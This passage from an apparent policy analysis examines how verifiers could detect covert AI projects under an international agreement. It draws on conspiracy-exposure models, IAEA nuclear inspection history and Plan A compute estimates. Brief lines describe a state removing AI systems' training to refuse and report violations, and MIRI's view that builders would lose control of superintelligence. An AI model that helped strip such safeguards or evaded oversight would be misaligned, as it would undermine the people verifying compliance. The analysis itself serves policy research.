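Nobody knows the value of *p* for a secret AI project. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated *p* for three American secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He calculated it from the number of people involved and the time until exposure, assuming that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by then. The last two columns apply his estimates to the formula above.

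| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* | Exposure in a year, 100 people | Exposure in a year, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 2.4% | 22% |

Grimes wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out, so he used the lowest value of *p*, which favors the conspirators. With that value, he found that a secret known to about 2,500 people would have a 5 percent chance of exposure within five years.

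This result is discouraging for a verifier because a covert AI project could be much smaller and might need only a year or two. If the project involved 500 people and lasted two years, the chance of exposure would be 0.4 percent at Grimes's lowest value and 22 percent at his highest.

### Problems with the estimates

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count those still hidden, so the true value could be lower. But Grimes also counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 knew, his method would give a *p* about 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his estimate is more likely too low than too high, but three very different cases are too few to settle the question.

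Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who revealed the three secrets were not conspirators. They worked in or for the institutions involved, discovered what was happening and objected to it. This weakens Grimes's model, but it supports a whistleblower program that includes people who work near a covert project but are not part of it.

The 2016 model also has a mathematical flaw. In some versions, the probability that a secret has come out falls as the people who know it die, even though an exposed secret cannot become hidden again. mjrobbins (2016), a commenter on the journal's website, argued that the error left Grimes's conclusions unchanged only because he had tested too narrow a set of cases. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a formula without this flaw.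 The flaw does not affect the 2016 model's estimates for a project with a constant number of staff.

Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* says that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. A government would therefore try to limit how many people understand the project. If only 50 of 1,000 workers knew what the site was for, the annual chance of exposure at a *p* of 0.1 percent would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent.

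### Why people in a covert project would not act independently

The formula assumes that each person stays silent or speaks up independently of the others. But everyone in a covert project would have passed the same vetting and would face the same threats.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the state's security works perfectly and nobody talks, and a 10 percent chance that it fails, leaving each person with a 1 percent chance of talking in a year. The average value of *p* is still 0.1 percent, but with 1,000 people the chance of exposure is about 10 percent instead of 63 percent. It would remain about 10 percent with 10,000 people, because adding insiders does not make exposure more likely if none of them will talk.

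Isolation and fear can keep an entire staff silent, including people who dislike the project. Staff who live at a closed site may all lack a safe way to contact the verifier. If they expect the state to punish their families, they may all stay silent. Regular visits and asylum could help, but only if the state lets them attend the visits or leave the country.

### How likely insiders are to report

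Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. His judgment partly reflects the limits of the other methods he reviews, most of which apply only to organizations and chips that the verifier already knows about. The evidence on secrets better supports the more cautious rating by Baker and colleagues.

AI researchers may have strong motives to report a breach. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those who responded, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. In a randomly chosen team of 300, more than 100 people would hold that view. But a government would not choose its team randomly, and people who fear AI may still think their own country should develop it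 before a rival does.

Making the research illegal would also change who was willing to do it. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. One percent of 30,000 researchers would be 300, slightly more than the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-4. Those still willing to take part would probably be more committed, or more afraid of their government, than the average researcher today.

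### What a verifier could do with a report

One person's testimony may not be enough to establish a breach. The accused state would deny it and might try to discredit the witness. Hagen notes that even apparent confessions do not reliably convince experts that a conspiracy took place, because it is often hard to know how much weight they deserve.

Reports are most useful when they name a building, because inspectors can then examine the site or ask to visit it. If inspectors learn only that a project exists somewhere in a country, they still have to search the whole country. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches of offices and computers, where researchers may have left notes and records of experiments.

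Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then focus inspections and interviews on the suspected people or places, and use more intrusive methods if doubts remained. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off its declared clusters during the investigation. A secret data center could keep running, but losing the use of the declared clusters might persuade the state to cooperate.

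### Fewer insiders as AI research becomes automated

All these methods weaken if AI systems replace the people who might talk. Scher expects that AI will do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If automation reduced a project from 1,000 people to 100, the yearly chance of exposure at a *p* of 0.1 percent would fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. The state could also vet and watch 100 people more closely, which would lower *p*.

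Baker and colleagues think that a secret data center would still involve some people even if AI could do all the engineering. Leaders would make decisions, and workers would have to build and maintain the data center. But the state could use an existing building and tell the maintenance staff little about what the chips were doing.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training or leave it out, but the people who did so would know about the breach. This might take only a few people, though, and they could reuse the altered system in every later project.

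Scher points out that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power, but that with sufficiently capable AI it would need only computing power. The verifier would then learn little about a covert project by monitoring experts, and would depend more on finding the project's chips.

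## What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Nobody has yet searched for undeclared data centers under an AI agreement, so the closest practical experience comes from nuclear arms control. For about two decades, the IAEA focused on nuclear sites that states had declared, and it missed secret ones that several states built. It has since gained stronger powers, but it still depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

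### The record of three kinds of treaty

Baker reviewed three kinds of agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and similar agreements, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they comply. In arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their missiles and bombers and monitored each other. Other treaties ban nuclear tests, which sensors can detect from far away. For each kind, Baker described how verification worked and listed the known attempts at serious violations and whether anyone detected them. He relied mainly on reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.

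The strongest system of each kind has no known major failure, but each has faced few real tests.

| System | What tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA checks of declared sites (from the early 1970s) | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | Inspectors missed all four programs |
| IAEA checks with the Additional Protocol (from the late 1990s) | Undeclared activities in Iran | Inspectors detected them but could not establish the details |
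| US-Russian treaties with on-site inspections | A banned Russian missile | The United States accused Russia about five years after development began |
| International network of test sensors | Six North Korean tests | The network detected all six |

Baker found that in about 50 years, no state took enough material for a bomb from a site under the IAEA's standard inspections. States that wanted weapons built secret facilities instead. This fits the later argument by Baker and colleagues that a violator will choose the breach inspectors are least likely to discover.

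The negotiators of the early system knew it was not designed to find secret plants. Experts whom Baker cites, mostly without documentary evidence, say the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to do that. They also doubted that most states could build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone, and they thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search undeclared places. Designers of AI agreements make a similar assumption when they treat secret chip factories as infeasible. The assumption may hold for years and then fail, so inspectors would need authority to adopt new methods without waiting for every member to ratify them.

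### How three secret programs came to light

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year. They checked little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). *Timeline IRAQ* (Baute, 2004) reports that Iraq hid a weapons program for a decade, much of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them far wider access. Even then, the first team, in May 1991, found wrecked buildings with no equipment. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the team noticed an electrical supply far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the isotope that a bomb needs. The next team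 arrived unannounced at a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred trucks carrying the equipment away. In July, Iraq admitted to the enrichment program and to almost 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

The inspectors first looked for centrifuges, the modern machines for enriching uranium. The United States had abandoned the magnet method decades earlier, and Thorne warns against ruling out a technique because others consider it obsolete. A covert AI project could likewise use old chips, or production methods too inefficient for any company to use.

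In Iran, an opposition group revealed an enrichment facility at Natanz in August 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site. Iran declared it in February 2003, when it was building one plant there for about 1,000 centrifuges and another for more than 50,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains that until that month, Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran then accepted a rule requiring notice as soon as it decided to build. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or a state could legally keep a data center secret until the chips were about to arrive.

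The same report shows how much easier it is to check declared material than to find undeclared sites. Inspectors noticed that one small cylinder of uranium was lighter than Iran had declared, and Iran told them that 1.9 kilograms had leaked from two cylinders. But routine inspections had not revealed a plant for 50,000 centrifuges.

In Syria, the IAEA learned of a suspected reactor too late to inspect it. Israel destroyed the building, at Dair Alzour, in September 2007. The agency had received information about it by June 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Only in May 2011 did the agency conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not determine what three other suspected sites were (IAEA, 2012).

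Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The agency investigated Iran, Syria and North Korea mainly because of intelligence tips, and in Iraq its inspectors had exceptional powers after a war. It did not find the facilities in any of the four states mainly through its ordinary procedures.

Intelligence can also be wrong. Inspections in Iraq stopped in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002. Baute recalls that in the meantime people accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence, and that defectors could embellish or invent stories nobody could check. Within three months of returning, inspectors had dealt with most of the concerns governments had raised. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States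 and its allies invaded later that month, and their own search afterwards did not contradict the IAEA's finding.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the failure in Iraq and a dispute over North Korea's declarations, the IAEA began strengthening its system in 1993. It could introduce some measures under existing agreements, including satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for traces of nuclear material. Other measures required new legal rights, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement granting them, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*.

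The table compares inspectors' rights under the standard agreement with those under the protocol. The last column lists what similar rights might cover in an AI agreement.

| Subject | Standard agreement | With the protocol | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and most facilities that hold it | The whole fuel cycle from mines to waste, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment | Chip factories, memory and packaging plants, and their machines |
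| Access at declared sites | Facilities with nuclear material | Any building on the site, at 2 or 24 hours' notice | Every building on a data center campus |
| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, which the IAEA rarely uses | Other locations, to take environmental samples | Inspections of suspected buildings |

Baute argues that with these rights, inspectors could have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The protocol helps less against a secret site far from any declared one, because inspectors usually ask to see a location only after somebody suspects it. A state may also say it cannot admit them, though it must then try to satisfy them another way, such as by giving access to a place nearby.

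States can choose whether to adopt an additional protocol, and 141 had one in force at the end of March 2023. In early 2003, Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, arguing that only states with a protocol had to allow this.

Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while it had a protocol in force. While Iran was applying one, inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. The record is encouraging but short. The protocol may deter cheating, but a state that intends to cheat can decline to join. The IAEA often cannot reach a firm conclusion even about states that have joined. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

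Inspectors also need continued access. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

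### Three inspections or seven

No verification system finds everything, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national security outlet War on the Rocks, illustrates this with the talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy. By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

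Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments. The American number had fallen quickly. President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that the United States had previously insisted on 12 to 20 inspections and had since asked for eight to ten. Officials in his administration disagreed about how many inspections the United States needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

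Better seismology may explain part of the drop, but it could not show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. If 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the test site, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. Whether either chance was enough to deter a government from testing depended on how much it feared getting caught.

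The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the number was not the only obstacle. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but supporters replied that it would be difficult and the state might still get caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could make a similar argument about underwater data centers. Engineers can estimate how hard one would be to build and detect, but governments would have to decide whether the remaining risk justified rejecting an agreement.

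Daley expects this kind of dispute to escalate. A state that fears spying will restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. His argument deals mostly with secrecy, cost and legal precedent, and covers only AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring for finding hidden sites.

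Nuclear work leaves traces. Enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles, which can remain after the equipment is gone. In North Korea, IAEA inspectors found on their first inspections that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Chips leave no such residue, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A former data center might still have an oversized electrical supply, as Tarmiya did, but this would not prove what had run there, so inspectors would need to arrive while the chips were still in the building.

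An undeclared nuclear plant is also suspicious in itself, because states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one, whereas an unlisted room full of servers might belong to a company that neglected its paperwork. Nuclear plants can still be hard to recognize. Iraq passed off an enrichment plant as a transformer factory, and a data center inside an ordinary industrial building would probably be at least as hard to recognize.

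AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors in the quantities they need to detect. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of what one weapon requires. Even a few weapons would change a state's military position, while a few missing chips would not matter. If an agreement covered only clusters of tens of thousands of chips, inspectors could tolerate many small errors, and a violator would have to hide and power far more hardware. This advantage mostly disappears under a strict limit such as the one in the MIRI draft, which a state could break in three months with a few hundred H100s.

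Advanced AI chips are also easier to track at their source than uranium, because a state has far fewer places to get them. Iraq imported some of its unreported uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and extracted some from phosphate ore while making fertilizer.

The biggest difference is that AI technology changes faster. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA can schedule inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a theft before the state could finish a weapon. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given AI capability. If that rate continued, the requirement would fall about 700-fold in six years, which is how long it took to approve the Additional Protocol after Iraq's program was discovered.

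Detection that was fast enough for missiles could be too slow for AI. Five years after the United States accused Russia of violating a missile treaty, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the banned missiles. A state could train a model on a secret cluster within months and then copy the model to other sites.

### Programs that nobody discovered

Like the secrets Grimes studied, these cases exclude any that are still hidden, so they cannot give a true detection rate. Baker lists four states that built secret facilities while the IAEA was checking only declared ones. If no other states did so, all were eventually discovered. If one more did and remains undiscovered, the share discovered is 80 percent, and if there are four more, it is 50 percent. The known delays before discovery are also probably shorter than typical, because the best-hidden programs are the most likely to be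 missing from the list.

South Africa secretly built seven nuclear devices, dismantled them by 1991 and told the world in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. South Africa built them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this was not a failure of the treaty's inspections, but the public learned about the devices because the government chose to disclose them.

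Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain hidden. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require other countries to know about the weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The argument about deterrence is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for weapons research or cyberattacks without revealing that the model exists.

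## Estimates of how much computing power a state could hide

Most research on undeclared compute examines one detection method at a time. An appendix to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead estimates how much a state could hide from all the methods combined. It gives an 80 percent chance that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power.

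The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario about Plan A, a policy the group recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both countries' inspectors monitor. AI development continues there under a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

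### What the estimate assumes

The estimate applies to one specific case:

- China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently.
- The United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A.
- The United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.
- The result is a share of the world's AI computing power on the day the deal starts.

The main detection methods are familiar. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide easily, and that the countries would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The appendix also considers technologies that do not yet work well enough. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, names two of them, lie detectors and AI systems that could audit an organization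 without revealing its secrets.

The assumption of competent American policy matters a great deal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, or about 2.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of that year. This is well above 1.4 percent, even though the smugglers had to get the chips past export controls, while a government could simply withhold chips it already had. The comparison isn't exact, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers and investigators found evidence of some of the schemes. But it suggests that the 1.4 percent estimate would be too low for a deal that relied on enforcement as weak as it was in 2025.

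The tools for monitoring data centers would also have to be ready, which Alexander expects to take one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that without them, countries that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check compliance in other ways, such as with inspectors and satellites.

Requiring unambiguous evidence raises the estimate, because some of the computing power that counts as hidden could be in places the United States already suspects. The Megaspeed case showed that a government can spend more than a year investigating missing chips without being able to say publicly that a violation occurred.

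### How the published figures fit together

Discussions of Plan A have included several other figures for hidden computing power. They seem to conflict, partly because some are percentages and others are numbers of chips. Plan A projects that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the figures can be compared. The last column gives the size of a 90-day training run at 40 percent of peak speed.

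| Figure | H100e | Share of world total | Detection it allows for | 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | Up to the start of the deal | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | None, since the project is assumed to exist | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | None, according to an author | 4.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
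| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | Up to the start of the deal | 8.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Chips not located, from "98.5 percent located" | 3 million | 1.5% | Up to the start of the deal | 9.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

None of these figures allows for the chance that somebody finds the project after the deal starts. An author described the median of 1.5 million as "before accounting for detection" but did not say whether that included detection during the diversion. If it did, the median and the interval measure slightly different things. The authors chose the 500,000 for one version of their story. It falls within the interval but is neither a median nor a forecast.

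The 98.5 percent figure comes from Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the authors' interval, so it is probably a rounded worst case. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. That figure describes where chips are now, and a state could still leave some of those data centers out of its declaration or move chips out of them.

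Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. This does not follow from the estimate, which is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. If China had 10 percent of the world total, or 20 million H100e, the hidden 2.8 million would be 14 percent of its computing power. If it had 5 percent, close to what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, they would be 28 percent.

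He adds that China could be just as confident about American chips, but gives no separate estimate. The United States has far more chips, so the same percentage error in China's count would leave many more uncounted.

### Why later detection matters

A project with 500,000 H100e would be hard to keep hidden for years. If it used H100s, it would need at least 500 MW of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a single 100 MW site would be difficult to conceal. If the state divided the chips into clusters of 5,000, it would have 100 secret sites to build, supply and guard. Newer chips would need less power, but probably still enough to make the project hard to hide.

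The paper likewise considers it very likely that somebody would eventually detect a project of this size, though it is less certain of this than of its other conclusions. In the scenario, the two countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because lie detectors and AI auditing have improved. This confidence depends on inventions that may not be made. Larsen wants researchers to develop lie detectors openly, so that no single government or company controls them.

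### Why a hidden project might advance slowly

The authors are less worried about 500,000 hidden H100e than the number might suggest. According to Alexander, they calculate that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and gain a decisive advantage over other countries. Their main reason is that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be used for AI research and development, so the open projects would have 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden one.

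How much this slows the hidden project depends on how closely research speed follows computing power. If the two were proportional, the hidden project would need 200 years to make the progress that the open projects could make in one year at their starting size. If research speed grew with the square root of computing power, the hidden project would need 14 years, or about eight years if it had 1.5 million H100e.

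Researchers disagree about which rule is closer to the truth. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The study by Barnett that Scher cites suggests that scale matters less, because about half of the advances it examined had probably needed very few chips. Both claims could be true if most advances take little computing power to discover but the few that take a lot account for most of the improvement.

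#### Algorithms that leak

The hidden project would immediately get any new algorithm discovered elsewhere, because Plan A requires companies to publish all their AI research so that each country can see what the other is doing. Plan A accepts this risk, and therefore slows algorithmic progress and relies on adding computing power instead, since the monitored chips cannot be moved to a secret site.

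The paper also distinguishes between advances that spread easily, such as a better model architecture, and those that do not. A secret project would have trouble copying huge collections of training tasks, software designed around particular hardware, or methods that work only at very large scale. The paper recommends that regulators steer companies toward these harder-to-copy advances.

The table below shows how much the argument depends on slowing algorithmic progress. It lists how long until the hidden chips could do what the open projects' 100 million H100e could do when the deal began, if every improvement leaks and each year's improvements reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a fixed factor.

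| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 500,000 hidden H100e | 1.5 million hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 7.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 13 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 times | 29 years | 23 years |

At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, the hidden project would reach that level in about five years. To delay this for at least ten years, the agreement would have to keep improvement below about 1.7 times a year if the project had 500,000 H100e, or about 1.5 times a year if it had 1.5 million.

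The calculation is probably pessimistic, because some improvements would not leak and others would not work on a small cluster. Chips also break down, and a hidden project would struggle to replace them once inspectors were tracking new production. But the hidden project might need much less than the research capacity of 2029 to be dangerous if the open projects were already close to an intelligence explosion when the deal began.

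In the scenario, the open projects also keep advancing until the mid-2030s, when they pause with AI about as capable as the most capable people. They plan to spend around ten years solving safety problems before going further. A hidden project would have no reason to pause and could use those years to catch up, although the rest of the world would by then have millions or billions of very capable AI systems to help find it and defend against it.

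#### When the deal starts

One co-author wrote that covert projects become "much more worrying" if the deal begins after AI can automate coding. A hidden project would then start with AI systems that could do much of its research, and it would need fewer people who might reveal it. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that point. The co-author thinks the outlook is very good with that timing and would be even better with an earlier start.

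Starting earlier also reduces the number of chips available to hide. The world had perhaps 36 million H100e at the end of September 2026, compared with 200 million in the scenario at the start of 2029. A state that could hide 1.4 percent of the total would have about 500,000 H100e at the earlier date and 2.8 million at the later one. The share might be higher with an earlier start, though, because governments would have had less time to improve their records.

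### Public objections and the authors' replies

Several critics argued that limits on data centers would fail if someone found a much more efficient algorithm. One commenter estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about one petaFLOP/s, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. An H100 is about as fast, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain would let 1.5 million H100e run about 1.5 million human-level AIs. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, but if one were found, a small share of the world's chips might be enough to make the limits fail. An author replied that the plan heavily limits algorithmic progress partly because of this risk, and that the 1.5 million figure did not account for detection.

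Another critic wanted to go further and ban researchers from sharing new AI methods, as the United States restricts knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under this plan, Chinese officials and researchers would work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. One author replied that they were open to stricter rules given enough political support, but that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

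A further comment raised a problem with the stricter version. If only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. The agreement would then hold only if both feared the technology enough not to use it, even while suspecting that the other might. The critic conceded that such a discovery would be very bad news even if only the two governments had it, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

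Tom Davidson objected to the plan's growing stock of monitored chips, which he called "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, countries could quickly switch those chips to the research it had prohibited. Larsen acknowledged that a version of Plan A could limit computing power instead of algorithms, and that this might be easier to enforce. But a hidden project would then have a larger share of the world's computing power, because there would be fewer monitored chips.

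The team presents its estimate as tentative. Larsen writes that many of its members "had different intuitions" about covert projects and that they still have substantial uncertainty. He thinks more work could greatly improve the analysis and reveal other ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

### When cheating is worth the risk

A state should cheat only if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty:

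(1 − *d*) × *s* × *G* > *d* × *L*

Here *d* is the chance that others detect the project in time to stop it, *s* is the chance that it succeeds if they do not, *G* is what the state gains from success, and *L* is what it loses if caught.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units if a secret project succeeded undetected and lose 100 units if the project were detected, and that an undetected project has a 30 percent chance of success. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so cheating has a positive expected value. At 25 percent, the expected gain falls to 22.5 and the expected loss rises to 25, so the expected value is negative. The break-even point is about 23 percent.

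A smaller hidden cluster is less likely to succeed, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter a state from building one. If the chance of success fell to 5 percent, the break-even chance of detection would fall to just under 5 percent. But smaller clusters are also harder to detect. A state would look for the size at which the chance of detection was lowest relative to the chance of success, so verification has to be good enough at every size.

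The result also depends on what happens after detection. If other countries were only half as likely to act on the evidence, the expected penalty would be half as large, and the break-even point in the first example would rise from 23 to 37.5 percent. The AI Futures Project describes its scenario as a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Other countries could threaten a country's declared data centers without knowing where its secret one is, but they would still need convincing evidence that the secret one existed.

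The penalty for cheating may differ between the two countries. Alexander suggests that China would welcome an agreement partly because it is behind the United States, so an enforced tie would improve its position. China would lose that benefit if its cheating ended the deal. The United States might have less to lose from a return to open competition, and so might be harder to deter.

MIRI responds to the objection that states would simply cheat by disputing that they would gain from it. It expects that whoever builds superintelligence with current methods will lose control of it, and that everyone will die as a result, including the people of the country that built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to build superintelligence in secret, even if it had no chance of getting caught. In the formula, its gain from cheating, *G*, would be negative.

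This reply is strong only if leaders accept MIRI's view of the danger and keep accepting it. A government could sign an agreement because it feared losing a race, yet believe that its own scientists could control the technology. It might also want secret military AI that was well short of superintelligence but could still bring real gains. MIRI's draft agreement also includes extensive verification, so it does not rely on shared fear alone. Without any agreement, states could build the same systems openly and with far more chips.

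### How much hidden computing power is tolerable

Plan A and the MIRI draft reach different conclusions about the same hidden cluster because they have different goals. A state running 500,000 H100e at 40 percent of peak speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than an hour and a half. Under Plan A, the same cluster might be tolerable for a decade, because the agreement only has to keep the hidden project from overtaking the monitored projects before the monitored projects have solved the main safety problems.

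| Purpose of the agreement | Hidden amount that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Prevent any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | About 325 H100e for 90 days |
| Prevent any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 325,000 H100e for 90 days |
| Keep a hidden project from a decisive advantage for ten years | More than 500,000 H100e, if the Plan A authors are right |

The figures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 1,500. The last figure is also much less certain because it depends on a forecast of AI research, while the others need only arithmetic.

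How much hidden computing power is tolerable also depends on how many chips everyone else has. *AI 2040* includes an alternative called Plan S, under which countries would stop AI development for much longer. One version would dismantle the AI chip industry. A participant in the discussion of that version pointed out that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give it a great deal in a world with few other AI chips. Verifiers would therefore need to find hidden chips more reliably under a strict agreement than under a permissive one, and keep doing so for longer.
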